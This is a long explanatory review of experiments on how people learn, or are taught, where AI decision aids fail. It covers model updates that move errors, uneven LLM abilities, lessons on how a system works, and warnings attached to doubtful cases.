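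Two-sided errors are probably the normal case. The X-ray system that did badly on patients without a chest drain still caught some of those cases, and it also made mistakes about patients who had one. A radiologist watching it case by case would have been in roughly the same position as the workers who stayed at 50%. The radiologist who found the pattern was reviewing a collection of the system's mistakes, which made the pattern much easier to see.

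The successes also need some discounting. To exclude people who weren't really trying, Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers, which left about 19 out of 25. An honest worker who never found the rule would also score low, so the results probably make learning look easier than it was. The game required no skill at the task itself, whereas a doctor has to think about the patient and the classifier at the same time. Marvin had no inner workings worth knowing about, so the game shows that people can learn a failure pattern without knowing how a system works, but not whether such knowledge would have helped them learn it faster.

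Players of the game also knew the outcome after each round, whereas many real users have to judge it from the output. Han (2026), in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that users of speech translation understood the system better with practice, especially if they knew a little of the source language. They relied mainly on surface signs of error, which are present in garbled sentences but not in fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Users who learn only from the errors they notice will get a distorted idea of where the system fails.

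### When an update moves the errors

The companion study, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), tested what happens when a developer improves the aid after people have learned its faults. It gives the example of a doctor who has worked for a year with a classifier that is 95% accurate and has learned that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps accepting the advice.

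In the same kind of test with Marvin, each worker played 150 rounds, and halfway through Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, Marvin's errors after the update all fell within the old pattern. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects that it had previously got right. The first group earned more after the update. The second did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its faults again.

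The payoffs show how large this effect could be at worst. Take 100 objects and a worker who knows all 20 of the old Marvin's errors. The new Marvin makes 15 errors, which may all fall among those 20 objects or all fall elsewhere. The worker's average earnings, in cents per decision, would be:

| Marvin | Worker keeps using the old rule | Worker has learned the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not updated, 80% right | 3.2 | – |
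| Updated to 85%, errors within the old pattern | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Updated to 85%, errors all in new places | 0.2 | 3.4 |

The better model is worth at most an extra 0.2 cents to a worker who already knew the old errors, while moving the errors costs that worker 3 cents a decision until they notice. A worker who had never learned the old errors and accepted every recommendation would gain from either update, so the most experienced operators can lose the most from an update.

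Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{number of cases that both } h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ get right}}{\text{number of cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}$$

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. In the example above, the update that moved all of Marvin's errors would score $65/80$, or about 0.81.

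They also calculated the compatibility score for learned systems that predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, comparing a model trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000. The larger training set always improved overall performance, but every new model got some cases wrong that its predecessor had got right, with compatibility ranging from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a simple statistical model that predicted deaths. Its area under the ROC curve rose from 0.68 to 0.77, yet it was wrong about 60% of the patients whom the earlier version had got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic change, and a routine update to a mature product might well introduce fewer new errors.

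Developers can reduce this problem by adding a training penalty for every new error on a case that the old model handled correctly. When Bansal and colleagues did this, they could make updates more compatible up to a point with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell when they increased compatibility beyond that. The full version of the study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, presents this as a trade-off for developers to make. To make it, developers need to know whether operators have learned the old model's faults, because if they haven't, there is no such knowledge for a compatible update to preserve.

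Even without an update, the most accurate model isn't always the most useful. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers a person who can either quickly accept the model's answer or spend time solving the problem properly. A slightly less accurate model can be more useful to this person if more of its correct answers come in cases where the person can safely accept them without checking.

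### Uneven abilities

Unlike Marvin, which did one job, a chatbot does thousands. Nobody can watch it attempt them all, so users have to guess how it will do on new tasks from the ones they have seen. This is hard because the abilities of generative AI are uneven, or "jagged". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that can summarise vast amounts of text and speak dozens of languages, but can fail to count the letters in a common word. Success at a hard task is weaker evidence of success at an easy one with these systems than with a human colleague.

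To study how people predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such predictions for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each person estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then re-estimated the chance for the first question. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests, on subjects from law to arithmetic.

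For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the reason was usually recognisable. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to lower their confidence in an answer about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy didn't raise their confidence in arithmetic. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A model that Vafa and colleagues trained on the survey estimated an average 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one.

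These are reasonable habits, but they can make a better system worse in use. Write $t(x, f(x)) = 1$ when model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and let $h(x \mid f)$ be the share of the work that people give the model in the form of question $x$. What the users get out of it is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)),$$

and $h$ depends on what they believe about $f$. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second can do everything the first can and more. But people who see it solve hard calculus problems will probably trust it with all of mathematics. If they give it equal amounts of the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the limited model, which they use only for arithmetic, makes no mistakes.

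Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, from small open ones to GPT-4. They scored each model by how well its answers matched what people would expect after seeing it answer one question. For users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, with 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who demanded 99% confidence because mistakes would be very serious, it scored lowest, but only by a small margin, with 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model. The calculation relied on the trained model's estimates of human beliefs, and nobody in the study used a language model to do a task. It is plausible that people trust impressive systems too much, but this is fairly weak evidence for it.

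### Failing at easy things

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested the expectation that problems that are hard for people will also be hard for an AI system. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to human volunteers and, in August 2023, to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the volunteers 67%. That system is long out of date, but it suited the experiment because it failed about as often on the problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

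The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. Other people's choices seem to influence predictions about AI more generally. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in various decision problems, and on average their predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

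Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one problem and asked them for a new prediction about another. Participants lost more confidence after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. The paper's regression implies a modest difference of about five percentage points between a typical easy problem and a typical hard one.

Longer experience didn't remove the expectation. In a further experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either an AI system or a randomly chosen person, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The 30 easier problems had a blue border and the 30 harder ones a green border. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for blue and the AI for green. When the researchers presented the AI as "Morgan", with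 a human-like logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it, 34% of participants chose the AI for both colours at the end, and 55% chose the best policy. When they presented the same system as a "black box", 15% chose the AI for both colours and 73% chose the best policy.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a human-like presentation encourages people to think in terms of general ability, so they assume an AI that beats people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones. They may well be right, but the experience they offered participants was also uninformative. A participant who gave half of the blue problems to people and half to the AI would see only 15 results for each. Even though people succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%, the AI would do at least as well as the people about three times in ten by luck. These small samples can't explain the difference between Morgan and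 the black box, however. In an earlier and larger sample, where the researchers hadn't labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level, the black box again reduced the number of participants who used the AI for everything but didn't increase the number who found the best policy.

The same researchers ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Some of these answers were understandable, such as telling someone who asked which car seat to buy where in the car to install it. Others were odd, such as recommending a brand of baby food. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but the odd ones reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the odd answers wanted a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who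 had seen the understandable ones. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the people who turned it down were judging it as they would judge a person who talked nonsense.

Anthis and colleagues expected to find something similar with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They recruited 577 American adults and showed each of them ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The bidding rules made it in each person's interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

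More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams, after which they averaged 23 cents, and failures on hard ones, after which they averaged 25. Easy failures seemed to lower participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than hard ones did, according to a questionnaire. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after seeing five easy failures than after five hard ones.

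This doesn't really contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. With a reward of 50 cents, a loss of five percentage points of confidence is worth 2.5 cents, and Anthis and colleagues had planned their study to detect differences of about 5 cents. Their more striking result may be that bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's average return fell by 20, from 45 cents at a 90% success rate to 25 cents at 50%. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, and doubts about their own ability probably held down the bids for the more reliable tool.

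Comparing average bids also shows how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they knew when it would fail. Someone who understood that the tool fails on complex diagrams should bid high for simple diagrams and low for complex ones, and averaging the bids would hide this difference.

### Strange patterns and hidden ones

Anthis and colleagues explain why easy failures did so little harm by distinguishing *alignment*, how well a system's abilities match what the user already expects, from *clarity*, how easily the user can see what those abilities are. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a system that behaves as expected needs less watching, but people can also reach clarity without it. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a pocket calculator, which confuses nobody even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. In their experiment, the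 diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, so when a tool failed on the simple ones, its strange behavior was easy to see.

The distinction fits the results from the assembly line well. Workers had no reason to expect an aid to fail on small circles, but they learned the rule because it was clear. They failed to learn it when stray errors hid the pattern. This also suggests that operators can cope with a learned system's peculiar failures if those failures are consistent and visible. A system that has learned to rely on chest drains is a problem because its failures are both strange and hard to see.

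Anthis and colleagues haven't tested the distinction directly, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment in which the errors either depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. They expect hidden patterns to put people off more than strange ones. They would also tell some participants the pattern, to measure how much of the difficulty comes from having to find it.

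## Experiments on teaching people how a system works

Operators need many attempts to learn how an aid fails by watching it, and some patterns never become clear. Teaching them how the aid works might make this easier. Such lessons have helped people handle faults in conventional machines, as long as they could use the lesson to work out what to do next. Researchers have less evidence about machine-learning systems, and it is less encouraging. Knowing more about an aid can also make people trust it more without helping them spot its mistakes.

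### The control panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to make a light flash on a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. Half of the participants first learned the mechanism, which the researchers presented as a weapon from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the spaceship into a booster, the booster fed two accumulators that stored the energy, and a selector switch connected one accumulator or the other to the gun. One light showed whether the booster was working, and another whether the main accumulator was. This group had to answer every question in a quiz on the mechanism correctly before going on. The other half learned the operating steps by rote.

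Everyone practised the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults such as a dead accumulator. People who knew the mechanism took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, while the rote learners took 270. In tests on the same day and about a week later, people who knew the mechanism used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote learners. They were also better at leaving out pointless steps. When the booster failed, for example, the official procedure was to select an accumulator and press the firing button, even though the unlit booster light already showed that the gun couldn't fire. After a week, people who knew the mechanism took a short cut in about half of the cases where one was available, and rote learners did so in about a sixth.

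The lesson took 19 minutes on average and saved about 13 minutes of practice, so it was worth the time only because people performed better afterwards.

Kieras and Bovair thought that knowing a mechanism helps only if people can use it to infer the steps they need. In a second experiment, they gave ten new participants no procedures and asked them to think aloud while they worked out how to operate the panel. To deal with the first fault, a dead booster, the five who had been taught the mechanism tried about 10 actions each, compared with about 47 for the other five. Three of those without the lesson suspected the experimenters of tricking them. But with practice on the same faults, the people without the lesson needed only about 8 actions per fault by their third run, as few as the others had needed on their second.

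Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then tested which part of the lesson mattered. Some of the 30 new participants learned only what was connected to what, with neutral names for the parts and no story. Others learned the story and its invented physics, including antimatter and "energon rings", but not which switch controlled which part. The remaining participants learned either both or neither. They then had to work out the procedures for themselves, and needed these average numbers of actions:

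| | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Without the connections | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| With the connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections cut the number of actions by about 70%. The story made no statistically significant difference, but each group without the connections had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result counts against teaching general principles alone, because someone can understand why the gun needs so much energy without knowing which button to press.

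Even people with the right specific knowledge often failed to use it. In one fault in the first experiment, the main accumulator's light was on but the gun didn't fire. The light meant the accumulator was working, so the gun had to be broken and there was no point in trying the other accumulator. About 80% of the people who knew the mechanism tried it anyway, as did 90% of the rote learners.

People who knew the mechanism were also more likely to conclude, without pressing the firing button, that the panel couldn't work when it could. They made this mistake about 49 times, compared with about 15 for the rote learners, although they made far fewer mistakes overall. An operator who reasoned this way about a decision aid would reject good advice.

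### More trust, but not better judgment

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments on how people decide whether to believe an automated aid. Students looked at slides of terrain and judged, with the aid's help, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

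Explaining why an aid makes errors can easily lead people to excuse them. A student who hears that shadows sometimes cause the aid to make mistakes may stop treating its mistakes as a sign that it is broken, which is sensible only if the aid is good. To get more out of the explanation, the student would have to look for shadows and trust the aid less on slides that have them.

The payoffs in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game show how much this matters. If an aid is right 80% of the time, an operator who accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones earns on average

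$$4 \times 0.8a - 16 \times 0.2b = 3.2(a - b)$$

cents a decision. An operator who simply trusts the aid more will raise both $a$ and $b$, and if they rise equally the extra trust earns nothing. To earn more, the operator has to widen the gap between them.

Some explanations raise trust without changing how people respond to errors. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes an experiment with an aid that was right 87% of the time. People who received an explanation rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those who didn't, but they followed the aid's wrong advice about as often.

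A rule-based aid for avoiding collisions at sea produced a more hopeful result. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 72 students to steer a simulated ship and told them beforehand that the aid considered three things: how far apart the two ships would pass, how little the student's ship would have to leave its course, and whether the turn followed the rule of passing behind the other ship. The students followed 72% of the aid's correct advice to turn and 68% of its wrong advice. In an earlier experiment, with a version of the aid that ignored the rule, people had followed 66% of the advice to turn and 85% of the wrong advice.

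Much of the improvement came from cases where the aid correctly recommended a left turn even though this broke the rule. Students followed that advice 61% of the time, up from 48%. Students who didn't know that the aid accounted for the rule might reasonably have thought that it didn't. Knowing what goes into a recommendation can therefore remove a mistaken reason for rejecting it.

The lesson may not account for all of the improvement, however, because the aid had changed as well as the instructions. The students also remained poor at telling good advice from bad. The difference between 72% and 68% is small, and Pharmer and colleagues didn't find it statistically significant. Each student saw only four wrong recommendations, so any estimate of how they dealt with errors is fairly rough.

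### A writing assistant with deliberate mistakes

In some of the earlier research on learned systems, Kulesza and colleagues (2012, 2013) taught people how a music recommender worked. According to Rismani and colleagues, the lesson gave users a more accurate mental model and made them more satisfied with the recommendations. But a bad song does a listener little harm, and a satisfied listener may still be unable to predict when the next bad recommendation will come.

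Rismani and colleagues tested whether a similar lesson would help people oversee a writing assistant that makes mistakes. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job. Whenever a participant pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had programmed it to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. The suggestions came from a version of GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current language models, but this matters less because the researchers added the mistakes deliberately.

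Half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked: a language model produced suggestions from the text so far, the software filtered these before displaying them, and instructions typed into a separate box would change the results. The second group did better on questions about how the assistant worked, so the longer video seems to have taught them something.

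These participants accepted more flawed suggestions per word, and their letters had more language errors per word (a difference of 0.67 standard deviations). The researchers had expected the opposite. The participants also tended to find the assistant easier to use, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested. Their letters were about as good as other participants' in relevance, flow and tone.

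Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest overtrust as an explanation. People who understood the assistant may have seen it as more competent and checked its suggestions less. The researchers also suggest that these participants may have paid more attention to what the suggestions said than to the spelling. The interviews don't show whether either explanation is right, because participants in both groups said they had noticed errors and described similar ways of dealing with them.

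There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. In a pilot study with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned how the system worked were flawed, compared with 22% in the other group. Choosing at random would give 40%, so both groups avoided some flawed suggestions, and the group that knew more avoided more of them. The pilot was too small to establish much, though 48 people is also not a large sample.

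The analysis of accepted suggestions in the main experiment was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct it for multiple comparisons. The number of flawed suggestions accepted per word rises when someone accepts more suggestions of every kind, so the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed is a better measure of carelessness. The difference in that share was not statistically significant ($p = 0.084$).

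The difference in the finished letters is statistically stronger, but it includes mistakes that participants typed themselves. Two-thirds of the people who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who watched the long one. Rismani and colleagues tested whether native language affected which flawed suggestions people accepted and found no significant effect, but with 24 people in each group they could have missed one. Native speakers may also have made fewer mistakes of their own.

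A more basic problem is that anyone with good English could see the errors without knowing anything about the assistant. The video explained how a language model produces suggestions, but the mistakes came from an extra step that the researchers had added. If anything, someone who knows how language models work should expect fairly good grammar and worry more about invented facts. Participants who worried less about grammar may have drawn a conclusion that was sensible given the video but wrong for this assistant.

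Rismani and colleagues suggest that designers should focus less on explaining how a tool works and more on features that help people check its suggestions, such as signs of a suggestion's quality. That seems reasonable for a writing tool, where the user can read the whole suggestion in a few seconds. It is less clearly right for an aid whose errors the operator can't see. Rismani and colleagues themselves cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it.

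### General knowledge of AI

Many organisations would find it easier to teach everyone the basics of AI than to teach each operator about a particular aid. AI-literacy training is useful only if this general knowledge changes how people use their specific system.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, examined this connection in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

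Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge of AI with two quiz questions. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after 22% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. With increasing familiarity with AI, such as having read about it or heard about it from friends, the rate rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

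If this is right, a short AI course could make some people rely on AI too much. But the curve is less certain at the top than it looks. In the underlying equation, knowledge $k$ changes the logarithm of the odds of switching by

$$0.954k - 1.366k^2.$$

This formula peaks at $k \approx 0.35$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then falls. The bend is statistically significant, but only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions completely right. The 16% figure for the best-informed people therefore depends heavily on extrapolating a curve fitted to people who knew less.

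A lower rate of switching doesn't mean that people used the advice well, either. The rate combines switches after good advice with switches after bad advice, so the best-informed people may have rejected more of both. The study also measured what people already knew rather than teaching them. People who can answer questions about AI probably differ from others in many ways, and controls for education and a few other traits can't remove all of those differences.

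Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) came somewhat closer to testing AI-literacy training. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students learn the basics of AI and how to work with it responsibly. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were similar in age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched how trustworthy the advice was.

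The AI classes may have had little to do with this. Cadets also go through military training, expect to use such systems in combat, and were admitted to a selective academy. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey, so the most interested ones may have been more likely to take part. The public also answered at least two years earlier, when most people had much less experience with chatbots. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove that training caused the difference. West Point could test this by randomly choosing half of a class to take the AI lessons before the task and teaching the other half afterwards.

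### Failures that follow from the workings

Several of these experiments couldn't have shown that knowing how an aid works helps people predict its failures, because the researchers had planted the errors. Rismani and colleagues' software spoiled randomly chosen suggestions. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice about an aircraft was right. Pharmer and colleagues had their aid recommend the opposite of the best turn in four cases, regardless of what its three criteria implied. An operator could detect these errors by looking carefully at the sentence, the aircraft or the ships, but couldn't have used knowledge of how the aid worked to predict when the next one would come.

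The control panel was different because people could work out the consequences of its faults from the connections. The lesson helped most when people faced a fault for the first time. Kieras and Bovair expected this kind of knowledge to matter mainly in unfamiliar situations, such as troubleshooting or using a device for a new purpose, and when people had forgotten the steps. They didn't think it would help someone make a telephone call, because the procedure is simple and the caller already knows it.

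Parts of a decision aid resemble the panel. The classifier that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital might depend on a connection to the laboratory and a rule for filling in missing results. A doctor who knows about both could predict how the advice will change when the connection fails, even if it has never failed before. Knowing what an aid leaves out should also help. Someone who knows that the ship aid accounts only for distance, efficiency and the rule about passing behind can predict that it might steer them onto a sandbank.

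Operators can't work out the failures of the learned part in the same way, but specific facts about its training might help. If a radiologist learned that most of the training images of collapsed lungs came from patients who already had a chest drain, they might well suspect that the aid would be less reliable for patients without one.

This is still a guess, because none of these experiments compared a lesson on an aid's inputs and training data with an equally long lesson on its known failures. A fair test would need an aid with real faults, including some that the lesson on known failures leaves out. It should also include many cases that the aid gets right, because people who know the mechanism can reason their way to expecting failures that never happen, as some did with the control panel.

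## Experiments on telling people where a system fails

Developers can also tell operators where an aid fails without explaining how it works. Operators then don't need many attempts to find the failure pattern themselves. Experiments suggest that such warnings help somewhat, mainly when operators can work out the right answer once they know the aid's answer is doubtful.

### Warnings on doubtful cases

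Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements of how well an AI system performs on a particular kind of case. An example would be a note that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails, with no explanation of why it does.

The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each person one of three tasks: deciding whether a hotel review was genuine, saying what a satellite image showed, or naming a bird. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the same answers with a warning on the doubtful cases. The researchers later excluded 16 people, most for failing an attention check.

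There was no real AI. The researchers scripted its answers so that they could control how often it was right. Each participant labelled 30 cases. On 20 ordinary cases the AI was right 19 times, but on two groups of five it was right only twice and once. These were the weak groups:

| Task | AI right in 40% of cases | AI right in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews of fewer than 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
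| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Participants who saw the AI's answers were told that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the 30 cases. A warning such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" appeared next to each of the ten doubtful cases.

People with the AI and the warnings did better than people working alone in two of the three tasks, by about 14 percentage points with the reviews and 8 with the birds. They did not do significantly better in any task than people who had the AI without warnings. The experiment is good evidence that an AI with warnings can be better than no AI, but much weaker evidence that the warnings themselves improved overall accuracy. With only 25 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed an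 improvement of a few points.

In the satellite task, people working alone were right about 90% of the time. They had little to gain from an AI that was right 73% of the time, and those who used it could spot its mistakes about clouds and golf courses without a warning.

### Two ways a warning can help

The woodpecker task is the clearest case of people overriding errors they had been warned about. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. Those who saw the AI's answers without warnings tended to follow them and did significantly worse. People who also saw the warnings did about as well as those working alone, so the warnings mostly undid the harm the AI had caused.

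Warnings may also lead people to rely more on an aid in the cases the warnings don't cover. With the hotel reviews, the AI without warnings raised accuracy on the 20 ordinary cases by about 13 points, and the AI with warnings raised it by about 20. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that once people see that most errors fall into a few known groups, the AI's other answers look more dependable. This is plausible, but the seven-point difference wasn't statistically significant.

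Participants who saw warnings didn't report trusting the AI more or finding it more helpful. Dzindolet and colleagues' participants, by contrast, trusted an aid more after learning why it might err. A warning tied to particular cases may be less likely to improve people's overall opinion of the aid.

### When the operator has no better answer

The warnings made no significant difference to accuracy on short reviews or those with many exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues think participants often didn't know how to use the information. People working alone judged only 56% of reviews correctly, little better than chance, so those who distrusted the AI's answer couldn't rely much on their own judgment instead.

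There was a way out, however. A review can only be genuine or fake, so if the AI is wrong about 80% of the reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right about 80% of the time. A participant who accepted the AI's answer in the ordinary cases and reversed it in the ten doubtful ones would have got

$$19 + 3 + 4 = 26$$

of the 30 reviews right, or 87%, without knowing anything about fake reviews. In fact, the average accuracy stayed below the 73% that participants would have achieved by accepting every answer. Perhaps they didn't notice that the warning implied this strategy, or they were reluctant to use it. A warning that told them to choose the opposite answer might have worked much better.

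Knowing that an AI is wrong doesn't reveal the right answer when there are many possible answers. If the AI names the wrong bird out of ten species, nine remain. But the warnings in the bird task were about pairs of species that the AI confused, so they also pointed to the likely right answer. A red-headed woodpecker is also easy to recognise once someone knows to look at its head.

The value of a warning depends on what else the operator can do. A radiologist can take a second look at a doubtful X-ray, but a clerk has to find a radiologist to do it. In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, players who knew that Marvin, the AI adviser, was wrong could always get the right answer by pressing the "compute" button.

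Cabrera and colleagues also made the operator's job easier by putting the warning next to the case. Participants acted on a prediction somebody else had already made and didn't have to remember or recognise a failure pattern themselves. Even this took practice. In the review task, people with warnings began at about the same accuracy as people with the AI alone, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case. An operator who had read the same information in a manual six months earlier would find the task harder.

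### Finding the patterns automatically and teaching them

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to teach people failure patterns before they started work. They also automated finding and describing the patterns. In an earlier experiment, members of the team had shown people examples and asked them to describe the patterns themselves. Only about half described them correctly, and those people later performed significantly better.

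Their method starts with data on how people already use the AI. Volunteers do the task alone and then with the AI, and the researchers record when the person was right, when the AI was right, and when people chose the AI's answer. They look for cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should use it, because a lesson on even the AI's worst mistakes would be a waste of time if everybody already ignored them.

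The algorithm next looks for groups of similar cases. For photographs, it uses an existing model called CLIP to turn each image into a long list of numbers, so that images with similar descriptions get similar lists. It can then treat every image as a point in space and look for a region around some central point where one simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would improve people's decisions. It measures the improvement in a region $N$ as

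$$G = \sum_{i \in N} \left(\ell_i^{\text{habit}} - \ell_i^{\text{rule}}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if the decision about case $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose people currently make 14 mistakes on 40 similar road photographs and would make 6 if they followed the rule. The gain is then 8. The algorithm can reject regions that are too small, too large or too mixed for one rule to suit most of the cases. It adds regions one at a time and counts only the gain beyond what the earlier rules have already achieved.

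A language model then receives captions from 15 images inside each region and 5 outside it, and writes a description meant to distinguish the two groups. The algorithm checks the description by finding the image outside the region that fits it best and the image inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples, and the language model writes a new description. In one case, the model first described a region as highways at night in various kinds of weather. It left out that the highways were empty because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. After the algorithm added a picture of a busy city street as a counterexample, the model included the light traffic in its description.

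Finally, the operator takes a short course. For each region, they try an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description and the advice to use or ignore the AI. They can also see how accurate people and the AI are in that region and browse more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

The researchers tested the course on two tasks. In one, people looked at blurred photographs of roads and decided whether there was a traffic light, with help from an object-detection model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. Some people also received reminders during the test, which repeated the relevant description and advice whenever a case fell into a known region. Average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

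| | Road photographs | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after the course | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, after the course and with reminders | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Person with AI, reminders only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, after practice without descriptions | 80.4 | – |

The course raised accuracy on the road photographs by 5.4 percentage points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It also made people more accurate than the AI alone, which is rare in such experiments, and increased how often they used the AI's answer from 16.5% of cases to 25.5%.

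It is less clear whether the descriptions caused the improvement. One group practised on examples chosen by a different algorithm and found out whether they and the AI had been right, but never saw a description of a failure pattern. That group scored 80.4%, 2.2 points below the people who took the full course. The standard error of this difference is about 1.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Practice with feedback might have produced much of the improvement by itself.

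Reminders didn't help. With the photographs, people who had taken the course spent longer on each case when they got reminders (7.6 seconds, compared with 5.9 without them) but were no more accurate. With the exam questions, people who had only the reminders scored about five points lower than people who had the AI without reminders, although this difference was not significant after correction.

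Everyone in these experiments, including those who didn't take the course, saw a card with basic facts about the AI and its accuracy on several kinds of case. The experiments therefore tested what the course added to a short list of strengths and weaknesses. Part of the list for the road photographs was hard to use. It said the AI was 62% accurate when there were one to four traffic lights and 86% accurate when there were none. To know which figure applied, participants had to know whether the photograph contained a traffic light, which was the question they were trying to answer. At most, they could conclude that the AI often missed lights when there were only a few. Operators can use a description of a failure pattern to predict failures only if they can recognise the pattern before knowing the answer.

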